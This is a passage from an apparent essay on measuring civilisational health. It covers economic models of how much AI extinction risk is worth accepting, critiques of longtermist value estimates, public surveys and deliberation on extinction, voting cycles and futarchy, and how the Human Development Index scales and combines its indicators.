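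The calculation assumes that everyone gets the tenfold increase in consumption. If one person in ten received all the extra consumption, that person would have 91 times as much as before and the other nine would gain nothing. Average consumption would still be ten times as high, so the average alone would not show that the highest acceptable risk had changed. With γ = 1 it would fall from 28% to 7%, and with γ = 2 it would be less than 2%.

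In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies similar reasoning to advanced AI. The 6 in the illustration comes from his value for a year of life. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and a typical American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a small risk of extinction. Society has to choose how long to run it. As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable relative to extra consumption, and they should stop when:

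value of a year of life, in years of consumption = yearly growth rate / yearly extinction risk

With a risk of 1% a year, the right-hand side is 10, so society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. If γ = 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is about one in three. If γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years. But if the risk is 2% a year, the right-hand side is 5, which is below the starting value of 6, so society should not use the AI at all, even if γ = 1.

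Jones says that these yearly risks are made up, and that he is not trying to settle whether to shut AI down. His results are very sensitive to the risk assumed. With γ = 1, the optimal choice is to use AI for forty years if the yearly risk is 1%, but not to use it at all if the risk is 2%, and experts' estimates differ by much more than that.

In his second model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With the AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. In some versions the AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

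| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption justifies hardly more risk than 10% growth does, because people can benefit only so much from consuming more. Longer life makes far more difference, raising the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2 and growth is 10%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, and they can directly offset the years that extinction might take away.

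Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the infinite-consumption case with γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen life, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI does lengthen life, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer too. The same effect appears in a simpler case where the same number of people are born every year but live twice as long. The total number of years lived doubles, so a society that simply adds up those years should accept a risk of up to 50%.

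That conclusion depends on adding up everyone's years instead of averaging them, the same choice that came up with the Black Death. It also depends on what would happen without the dangerous AI. If medicine could double lifespans a century from now anyway, the gamble should get credit only for bringing that gain forward. Jones notes that waiting might be better if safety research could reduce the risk. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the levels in his tables.

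The models imply that poor people should be more willing than rich people to take the gamble, because in poor countries extra consumption is worth more relative to a year of life. In a global decision, no single level of acceptable risk would suit both groups.

### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Jones's models assume that a society without the risky AI faces no risk of extinction. But a world with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses remains at risk even if technological progress stops. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress usually improves the chance of long-term survival. Aschenbrenner, an investor who also writes about AI, developed an earlier version of the argument alone.

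Their simplest model assigns a yearly risk of catastrophe to each level of technology. If X is the sum of the yearly risks over all future time, then:

Probability of survival = e^(−X)

Each level of technology adds to X its yearly risk multiplied by the number of years society spends at that level. For example, suppose a dangerous period carries a 2% risk each year and leads to a technology level with almost no risk. If it lasts 50 years, X is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. If society gets through it in 25 years, X is 0.5 and the chance is 61%. If society stops advancing halfway through, the risk continues every year until a catastrophe happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of returning to the technology of 1924. The world might be safer at first, but it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again.

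If advanced technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so in this model faster progress can improve the odds of survival but can't worsen them. The model gives no reason to expect safety, however. The second model supplies one, by letting society give up some consumption to reduce the danger:

Consumption = A × x

Yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that society allows itself, from 0 to 1. α is positive, and β is larger than both α and 1. With α = 1 and β = 2, if technology doubles and society consumes all the gains, the yearly risk doubles. If society instead halves x to keep consumption where it was, the yearly risk halves.

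A poor society will choose consumption because it needs the goods. As it grows richer, further consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so it spends more of its gains on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality follows it as countries develop. Long-term survival is possible only if the risk falls fast enough to keep X finite, which in this model requires a high enough γ. The assumption that made Jones's society cautious therefore makes growth safer here.

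The argument holds when progress speeds up everything at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective policies improve on their own schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. With t in years, suppose protective policies multiply the risk by 1/(1 + t)². If dangerous technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)^0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A policy that sped up only dangerous AI would resemble the counterexample more than the main model.

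Some dangers come from developing a technology rather than living with it, such as the chance that a first test will go disastrously wrong. Running a given series of such experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but cancelling the most dangerous ones reduces it. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) account for both kinds of danger and conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth would raise both consumption and the chance of survival.

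The weakest assumption is that somebody will choose sensible safety policies. Leigh points out that every country benefits when one of them prevents extinction, so each is tempted to leave the expense to the others. He adds that unborn people can't vote or buy insurance. Growiec and Prettner (2025) warn in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lack of coordination could stop risk from falling as societies grow richer. In some versions of their model, people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. Aschenbrenner accepted in his early draft that an eventual catastrophe might be impossible to avert if larger economies were much more dangerous and research productivity fell fast enough.

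The philosopher David Thorstad had a different objection to that draft. According to a forum *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objected that the draft linked risk to consumption, when new technology is the more plausible source of the worst dangers. The later model links risk to technology directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection. A society still can't use the model to determine whether its own risk has peaked.

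Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, tries to quantify the trade-off for one danger, viruses that terrorists might engineer. He compares the past benefits of science for income and health with forecasts from a tournament of 170 people, half subject experts and half "superforecasters" with a good record on short-term questions. If civilisation is certain to survive, faster science is worthwhile unless the new dangers raise yearly mortality by more than about 0.15%, and the forecasts are well below that.

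The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear, partly because the experts' estimate of the yearly risk is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of Clancy's model, the experts' figures imply that anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should oppose speeding up science. With the superforecasters' figures, that threshold is vastly higher. People who agree about the benefits of science could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they trust different forecasters or value the future differently.

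### Doubts about the value of preventing extinction

Some estimates of the future's value are so large that they make almost any reduction in extinction risk look worthwhile. Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a billion people at a time for another billion years, which would allow 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Reducing the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives.

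Thorstad (2023) replies in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the reduction is larger than it sounds. Bostrom's figure refers to the risk over the whole billion years, but people alive today can mostly affect the risk over the next century or so. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need a constant extinction risk of less than two in a million per century. Ord's estimate for existential risk this century is about one in six, nearly 100,000 times higher.

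High risk in later centuries also reduces the benefit of surviving this one. If the extinction risk per century is always r, the expected number of further centuries is:

(1 − r) / r

That is 99 centuries when r is 1%, and only 4 when r is 20%. If people removed all the risk for one century and it then returned to r, they would add exactly one century to the expected total, whatever r is. On these assumptions, a higher risk doesn't make a completely safe century more valuable, although pessimists about extinction often argue that preventing it is urgent.

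Thorstad applies this to an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the value of spending $250 billion to reduce biological extinction risk by 1%. They assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth for another million years if no such catastrophe occurred. These are the costs per year of life saved in one of their three models:

| | Total risk of 1% per century | Total risk of 20% per century |
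|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–50 | $18–50 |
| Including other extinction risks | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| Also assuming that the reduction lasts one century | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

The original columns are identical because Millett and Snyder-Beattie did not include the other risks. Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The corrected figures are all well above this if the reduction lasts only a century, although many governments would pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life.

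The best reply is that high risk may be temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century but 0.01% in every later one. Humanity could then expect about 10,000 more centuries if it survived this one, and removing this century's risk would add 2,000 centuries to the expected total instead of one. Thorstad calls this idea the Time of Perils Hypothesis and thinks its supporters have mostly asserted it without defending it strongly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with him about the earlier literature and offer their curve as an economic reason to believe the hypothesis. The value of preventing extinction now therefore depends heavily on whether later societies will be safe.

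People alive today have a great deal to lose from extinction, even if humanity would not otherwise have a long future. Leigh reports a 2025 calculation in which Jones gave no weight to future generations. In some versions, spending 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI was still justified, and Jones's baseline figure was above 8%. Thorstad's corrections weaken the case for treating extinction as overwhelmingly more important than every other problem, but they do not undermine the case for prevention based on people alive today.

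In a 2025 book chapter, the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept that the future could be enormous but question whether extinction is special. Derek Parfit had argued that the difference between peace and a disaster that kills 99% of people is much smaller than the difference between that disaster and one that kills everyone, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. Alexandrie and Eden point out that this comparison assumes the survivors' descendants would eventually restore the population.

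They tested the assumption against three standard models of how many children people have. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, survivors have more land each and can support more children, so the population eventually recovers, as Europe's did after the Black Death. But in that model, anything that permanently increases resources also permanently increases the population, so protecting farmland could rival preventing extinction in importance.

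In a model where social customs determine family size, the population never catches up. If half the people die, every later generation is half as large as it would have been. In the third model, parents weigh children against consumption. Fewer workers means higher wages, so parents lose more pay when they spend time raising children. A large disaster may therefore reduce the long-run population by a greater proportion than it killed.

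To compare prevention efforts, Alexandrie and Eden divide the proportion of people lost in the long run by the proportion killed at first. Extinction scores 1 because both proportions are 100%. Smaller disasters also score 1 in the second model. In one version of the third model, a disaster that kills about 35% of people scores nearly 2.4. Alexandrie and Eden treat that figure only as evidence that a smaller disaster could score above 1.

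The comparison assumes that policymakers have already divided their money so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same number of present lives. This is doubtful, since governments often neglect rare disasters. Nobody can check a model of family size over thousands of years, and customs that lasted even ten generations would be unusual. The argument still shows that survival doesn't guarantee recovery.

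Alexandrie and Eden's clearest example is a nuclear war that kills half the population and destroys half the machines and buildings. Each survivor has as many machines and buildings as before, so wages stay the same and people have no economic reason to have more children. Average income could look normal soon after the war, while the population stayed at half of what it would otherwise have been.

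## Who decides what the measure contains

In Alexandrie and Eden's example of a nuclear war, an official who tracked average income would report a recovery afterwards, while one who tracked population would report a lasting loss. Somebody has to choose between the two figures or decide how to combine them. Basing the measure on what people care about would still require a method for finding out what that is and a rule for what to do when people disagree.

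### The values behind existential risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that a small group of researchers has already made this choice for everyone. They call the dominant way of studying existential risk the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. *Transhumanism* is the belief that exploring enhanced or artificial forms of human life is valuable. *Total utilitarianism* is the belief that outcomes should be ranked by their total well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. *Strong longtermism* is the belief that, at least in some situations, we ought to do whatever is best for the distant future. Together these beliefs make a huge, technologically advanced population the main thing to protect.

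Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is.
2. The most influential work on existential risk equates it with advanced technology.
3. Most people probably don't share the values behind that choice.
4. Policies based on it would affect everyone.
5. A much wider public should therefore decide which risks are worth taking.

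In a 2013 paper, Nick Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By this definition, a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Toby Ord leaves open what humanity's "potential" is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell whether they have secured their potential before they have decided what it is. They accept that almost everybody would want to avoid some futures, such as a nuclear winter, but expect much less agreement beyond those.

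There is little evidence for the third step. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association drew 760 responses, 90% of them from men. These figures give some indication of who holds the views, but little of what everyone else thinks. A person can also reject total utilitarianism and still want humanity to have a long future.

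Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that unpopular values may be correct, but they argue that relying on one unusual view is dangerous when nobody knows which view is right. Defenders of the field can answer that those who care most about the distant future will naturally be over-represented among the few who study it, just as bird lovers run most bird sanctuaries. This is a good defence of a research field but a poor one of policies that everyone has to live under. For example, Bostrom has discussed worldwide surveillance, illustrated by a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everybody wears, as a protection against technologies that could let a few people destroy civilisation. People who value privacy have a stake in whether such surveillance is adopted, even if none of them studies existential risk.

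### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments may not need the disputed values to justify preventing catastrophes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a definition that does not mention humanity's potential. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of such an event at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

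They propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion, and assume that it would reduce the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the population, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
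- Among 330 million Americans, that saves an average of 181,500 lives.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive. Even if later generations count for nothing, the benefit is $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. At that reduction, with the department's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

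The assumed reduction in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. It is a judgement that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand worlds like ours, and nobody can check it. There is some room for error, because on the cautious figures the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points. The case for preventing pandemics is firmer. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than the proposed pandemic measures cost.

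Shulman and Thornley also prefer cost-benefit analysis for a democratic reason. If a government treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would soon remove it. Cost-benefit analysis starts from what citizens will pay for their own safety, and can also include what they will pay to uphold their moral commitments, such as to animals or future generations. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilisation.

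This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks concern about catastrophe depends on longtermism. It doesn't settle what a measure of civilisational health should contain, because a catastrophe defined by deaths leaves out a peaceful loss of freedom or influence. Adding people's willingness to pay to protect their freedom and influence would help, but it would give more weight to the rich, who can pay more. A billionaire who offered $1 million for refuges would count as much as 200,000 people offering $5 each.

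### Asking people directly

A survey can give each person equal weight. Visitors to the OECD's Better Life Index, a website launched in 2011, rate eleven topics, including income, health, safety and civic engagement, from 0 to 5. The site then ranks countries by each visitor's priorities. A visitor who rates health 5, income 3 and everything else 0 gives health 62.5% of the weight. Visitors have tended to rate health, education and life satisfaction highly, and civic engagement low.

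These ratings don't show how much of one thing people would give up for another. The index scores each indicator by where a country falls between the worst and best results. If life expectancy ranges from 75 to 85, an extra year is worth a tenth of the scale. If the worst country improves to 80, an extra year is worth a fifth, even if people value health the same as before. Visitors also choose from a list that somebody else wrote. The list omits the survival of civilisation, so their ratings can't show how much they care about it.

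Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that 78% of a sample of Americans thought human extinction would be bad. They then used Derek Parfit's comparison, asking participants to rank peace, a disaster that kills 80% of people, and extinction. Participants who ranked these in the expected order then said whether the difference was greater between peace and the disaster or between the disaster and extinction. Those who chose the second difference judged extinction to be uniquely bad.

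| What participants read | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A promise that survivors' descendants would have a far better future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder may have helped people notice something they already cared about. It may also have pushed them towards the researchers' own concerns. The third version adds new information, so people could reasonably change their answers in response to it.

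Priorities also depend on how researchers ask about them. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. When asked about extinction on its own, 62.7% of American respondents agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked it against seven other goals, it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Yet when a third sample divided limited resources between reducing extinction risk and one current problem at a time, the average answer slightly favoured reducing extinction risk.

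In these surveys, the median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5% among American participants and 15% among Chinese participants. But the median American said the probability would have to reach 30% before prevention became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. Coleman and colleagues lowered this threshold by first asking about a risk to a city of a million people, but participants' priorities hardly changed.

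These results partly support Cremer and Kemp, since few people treat extinction as the overwhelming concern that a strong longtermist would. But participants' main reasons for thinking extinction bad included the loss of human progress and a duty to future generations, as well as the pain of those who died, so a measure that counted only present deaths would also be unrepresentative. Surveys can justify including survival in the measure, but they don't yield a stable weight for it.

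### Deliberation

People may give more considered answers if they have time to hear evidence and argue with one another. Between November 2010 and April 2011, Britain's Office for National Statistics held a national debate called "What matters to you?" It organised 175 events and received about 34,000 responses. Health, relationships, work and the environment came up often. The statisticians then drew up around forty indicators in ten areas, which also included personal finance, education and governance. They published the indicators side by side, so nobody had to agree on how to weight them.

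This was an open consultation, so people with strong views or spare time were more likely to take part. Officials also made the final selection. A citizens' assembly reduces the first problem by choosing members by lot and giving them months to work with experts. France's climate convention of 2019–20 brought together 150 people in this way. Its proposals included a crime of "ecocide", or severe destruction of nature, but parliament later passed a weaker offence. Even a well-run assembly may have little control over what happens to its conclusions.

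Cremer and Kemp want assemblies to review policies on existential risk, partly because they expect diverse groups to make better judgements. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. However, everyone in Hong and Page's model has the same standard for a good solution. Their result supports consulting widely about how to prevent a pandemic, but it can't show that a diverse group will find the right balance between freedom and safety. The better argument for including people in that decision is that it will affect them.

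### When majorities go round in circles

Deliberation may end in a vote that produces no winner. Suppose three groups of equal size have to decide whether a measure should put growth, welfare or survival first. Group A is poor and puts growth first, then welfare. Group B puts welfare first because it wants better lives now, and growth last because it expects others to receive the gains. Group C puts survival first because it fears extinction most, and growth second because growth can pay for protection.

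| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Growth | Welfare | Survival |
| Group B | Welfare | Survival | Growth |
| Group C | Survival | Growth | Welfare |

Groups A and C prefer growth to welfare, A and B prefer welfare to survival, and B and C prefer survival to growth. Every option therefore loses to another by two groups to one, although each group's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

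The person who sets the order of votes can then choose the result, because the option that enters last will win. If the groups vote on growth and welfare first, growth wins and then loses to survival. If they start with welfare and survival, welfare wins and then loses to growth. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can always avoid this problem while also meeting three conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options only by how people rank those two, and give nobody the power of a dictator.

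The groups could avoid the cycle by dividing points between the options instead of ranking them. Suppose each group has ten points.

| | Growth | Welfare | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Group B | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Group C | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Share of all points | 30% | 27% | 43% |

These shares could become the weights of an index. But if Group A exaggerates by giving all ten of its points to growth, growth's share rises to 43% and survival's falls to 40%. The other groups then have a reason to exaggerate too.

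Voting on one floor at a time can also help. Suppose the three groups want to limit the yearly risk of extinction to 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, and each prefers limits closer to its own. The middle figure beats either of the others by two votes to one. This works because the options all lie on a single scale. The groups would still need to check that they had the resources to meet all their floors together, which could reopen the original dispute.

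### Voting on values and betting on policies

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes separating disagreements about goals from disagreements about how to reach them. Voters would elect representatives to define national welfare and oversee its measurement. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when betting prices clearly indicated that it would increase expected welfare.

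The market would estimate national welfare with and without a proposed policy. Suppose officials will score welfare from 0 to 100 in ten years' time. Some traders bet on the score if a new transport policy passes, and others bet on the score if it doesn't. If the bets imply a score of 62 with the policy and 60 without it, the policy becomes law. The organisers then refund the bets on the score without the policy, and settle the other bets ten years later using the official score.

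Hanson argues that many countries are poor because they adopt bad policies that experts could have warned them about. A betting market rewards people who know more than the current price reflects and costs ignorant traders money. He cites several successes, including orange juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts and markets that beat Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts of printer sales. Those markets predicted clear results that were known fairly soon. A national welfare score would take much longer to arrive, and officials might change its definition in the meantime.

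The two estimates may also differ for reasons unrelated to the policy. If a government tends to propose tax cuts when it privately expects a boom, welfare will be higher after tax cuts even if they have no effect. Extinction is a worse problem, because nobody can collect on a correct bet that a policy will kill everyone. Suppose the policy in the example would raise welfare to 62 but carried a 5% risk of extinction, which would reduce the score to 0. Its expected score would be 58.9, lower than the 60 without it, but traders who cared only about profit would still price it at 62.

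Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone can separate values from beliefs so easily. People's support for growth, for instance, partly depends on what they think growth will do. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) considers thirty-three design issues for futarchy. But the three groups in the example could still vote in a circle, so the problem of choosing the measure remains. A bad choice of measure also does more harm under futarchy. A minister with GDP as a target may hesitate to adopt a policy that would ruin people's lives, but futarchy would adopt it if traders expected it to raise GDP.

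In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, Hanson has since suggested protecting the long term by giving a large weight, perhaps 30%, to a "sacred" goal that a civilisation could not reach if it collapsed. One of his examples is the date when a million people live in space. The rest of the weight would go to things like peace, income, respect and leisure. He thinks people abandon ordinary goals that demand large sacrifices but may suffer proudly for a sacred one.

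If both parts of the measure used the same scale, a policy that raised the space score by 10 points would add 3 points to the total. The market would approve it as long as the ordinary score fell by less than about 4.3 points. Whether that is a worthwhile trade depends on what the space score represents. Someone who sees space settlement as insurance against collapse might accept it, while someone who thinks people can have a good future on Earth would be giving up some of the ordinary score for another person's ideal. Hanson suggests that test markets could help find the weight most likely to prevent collapse, which would be useful, but voters would still have to decide how much preventing collapse matters to them.

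### Who is counted

All these procedures depend on people who are alive to answer, vote or trade. Future people can't do any of this, although they may greatly outnumber us and will live with the results. Critics who object to longtermism on democratic grounds therefore face the reply that letting the present generation decide everything is undemocratic too. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but can't veto them. Such a representative can defend interests that later people will almost certainly have, such as clean water, but can only guess at their tastes. The representative also can't settle whether it would be a loss if those people never existed.

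A measure of civilisational health can include the welfare of those who have no say in what it contains. Young children can't vote, but any decent measure includes their welfare, and the same could apply to animals. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and a human-centred measure would normally record cheaper meat as a gain. Under Shulman and Thornley's method, animals count to the extent that citizens will pay to protect them. If citizens stopped caring, the animals' suffering would drop out of the calculation without any animal suffering less. Counting animals directly would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide how a chicken's welfare compares with a person's. There are so many animals that their welfare could dominate the total even if each one had a small weight.

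The welfare of AI systems might also belong in the measure if they turned out to have experiences, as noted in the earlier discussion of AI successors. Giving them a vote on the measure's contents would be a separate and riskier step, because a company that could copy a system a million times could give itself a million votes. The measure could therefore include AI welfare even if only people voted on its contents.

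Ord similarly focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral argument, and he explicitly denies that only humans matter. On this view, "human-centred" describes who is responsible for the decision, but the term can also describe what a measure scores. A measure can be human-centred in one sense without the other. For example, a dictator could impose an excellent list of human capabilities, and a free electorate could choose to count animals equally with people.

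Anyone who calls a measure human-centred should state whose welfare it includes and who chose its contents. If it leaves out animals or possible AI welfare, its name should not imply that it covers the health of everything a civilisation affects. Publishing the result under several sets of weights would show whether a conclusion depends on a disputed choice of weights.

People's ability to revise the measure needs stronger protection than an ordinary weight provides. Better Life Index users tend to rate civic engagement low, and a majority could vote to give political influence no weight. If people then lost their influence, the measure would show no decline and they would have no way to correct it. Fear of catastrophe can make such a loss easier to justify. Cremer and Kemp point out that the nuclear threat led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch a nuclear attack.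 Guaranteeing people a minimum of power to change the measure would let later majorities choose different goals and correct the mistakes of earlier ones.

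## Turning the definition into indicators

Once people agree on what civilisational health should cover, they must turn that definition into figures that statisticians can collect. They have to decide whom the measure covers, what its components are and which indicators represent them. They also need minimum levels, a time horizon, a procedure for revision, and rules for scaling and combining the indicators. The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, is a useful case because economists have argued about nearly every choice in it.

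### Scope, components and indicators

The HDI covers only the people living in a country in a given year, so it leaves out later generations and harm that one country does to another. A country that moved its dirtiest factories abroad could improve its figures without making the world any cleaner. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls such effects spillovers, and found no indicators that give a comprehensive view of them. A measure for a whole civilisation can avoid part of the problem by scoring the world as well as each country.

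The HDI has three components: a long and healthy life, knowledge and a decent standard of living. The dashboard that the UN expert group proposed in May 2026 has 31 indicators. They cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet; present well-being; equity and inclusion; and sustainability and resilience. The group left out what it calls enablers, such as research and the capacity of the state, so that the dashboard would record only outcomes. This makes the dashboard easier to interpret, but a society's ability to survive a shock depends heavily on enablers.

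None of the 31 indicators measures whether people can vote or remove their government. The closest are the share of people satisfied with their last experience of public services and the share with confidence in the civil service, and an efficient autocracy could do well on both. The comfortable country ruled by an unaccountable council might score near the top. The expert group accepts that its indicators give only a partial view of human rights, and that torture and forced disappearances can't be meaningfully reduced to metrics.

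The choice of indicator can matter as much as the choice of component. The HDI measures knowledge by years of schooling, which a country can increase by keeping children in classrooms where they learn little. The UN dashboard uses the share of young people who reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics, which measures learning more directly. The dashboard's indicators of sustainability are less convincing. They include the share of people who say that most people can be trusted, and the share of young people who are not in work, education or training. These may affect how a society copes with a disaster, but they would not show that it had only ten days' stock of food.

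### How the Human Development Index scales its indicators

Years of life can't be added to dollars, so UNDP first converts each indicator to a score between 0 and 1:

Score = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give a minimum and maximum, called *goalposts*, for each indicator. Life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years, expected schooling for children from 0 to 18 years, and average schooling for adults from 0 to 15 years. Income per person runs from $100 to $75,000. UNDP uses the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount to the score.

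Benin's figures for 2023 show how the calculation works. Life expectancy was 60.8 years, so the health score was 40.8/65 = 0.628. Children could expect 10.4 years of schooling and adults had an average of 3.2, which gives scores of 0.578 and 0.213 and an education score of 0.396, halfway between them. Income was $3,806 per person, which scores 0.550. UNDP then takes the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together:

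HDI = (0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550)^(1/3) = 0.515

The choice of goalposts for the HDI involves judgements about value. Nine countries, including Norway and Qatar, had incomes per person above the $75,000 ceiling in 2023. Further income adds nothing to their scores, so no amount of growth could make up for even a slight fall in their life expectancy. Life expectancy has a ceiling of 85 years, which Hong Kong has already passed. The HDI would miss any further gain there, so longer lives could not make up for a fall in income. Such ceilings are a serious defect in a measure that people hope to use for a century.

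Scaling also affects how to read the latest results. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low; 2030 target slips to 2060* (2026) reports that the world's HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, a fifth of its average yearly rise between 1999 and 2019, while the world economy grew at its usual rate of about 2.3%. Because the income score is logarithmic, 2.3% growth in income per person would alone raise the world's HDI by about 0.001. If the 2.3% figure is per person, health and education together added almost nothing.

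### What each rule allows a society to give up

Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of its three component scores. UNDP changed to the geometric mean because an arithmetic mean lets a high score on one component fully make up for a low score on another. Suppose a society scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1.

| Rule | Overall score | What the society can give up without lowering it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | All of the weakest component, if another rises from 0.9 to 1.0 |
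| Geometric mean | 0.43 | A tenth of the weakest component, if another rises from 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | Eight ninths of both strong components |

If the weak component were freedom, then under the arithmetic mean a modest gain in health could make up for abolishing it. Under the geometric mean, the same gain would make up for only a slight loss of freedom, and a score of 0 on any component makes the whole score 0. The minimum allows no compensation, but it ignores everything except the weakest component, so both of the others could fall from 0.9 to 0.1 without changing the score.

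Few users noticed how little value the HDI could place on longevity in a poor country after the change to the geometric mean. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra yearly income per person would keep a country's HDI unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was about $9,000 in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that shortened the average life in Zimbabwe by a year but raised yearly income by 52 cents per person would therefore raise the country's HDI.

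The formula explains why. Under the geometric mean, a lost year of life lowers the health score by some percentage, and the income score has to rise by the same percentage to make up for it. For small changes, this gives:

Value of a year of life = income × ln(income / minimum income) / (life expectancy − 20)

In 2010 UNDP set the minimum income at $163, the lowest on record, which was Zimbabwe's income in 2008. Zimbabwe's income in the new index was $176 and its life expectancy was 47, so the formula values a year of life there at $0.50, within a cent of Ravallion's figure. The country's income score was so close to 0 that a few extra cents raised it by a large percentage. The geometric mean gives the most weight to the lowest component, which in Zimbabwe was income, so a year of life counted for little by comparison. With the same goalposts, the arithmetic mean would have valued a year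 of life at about $18.

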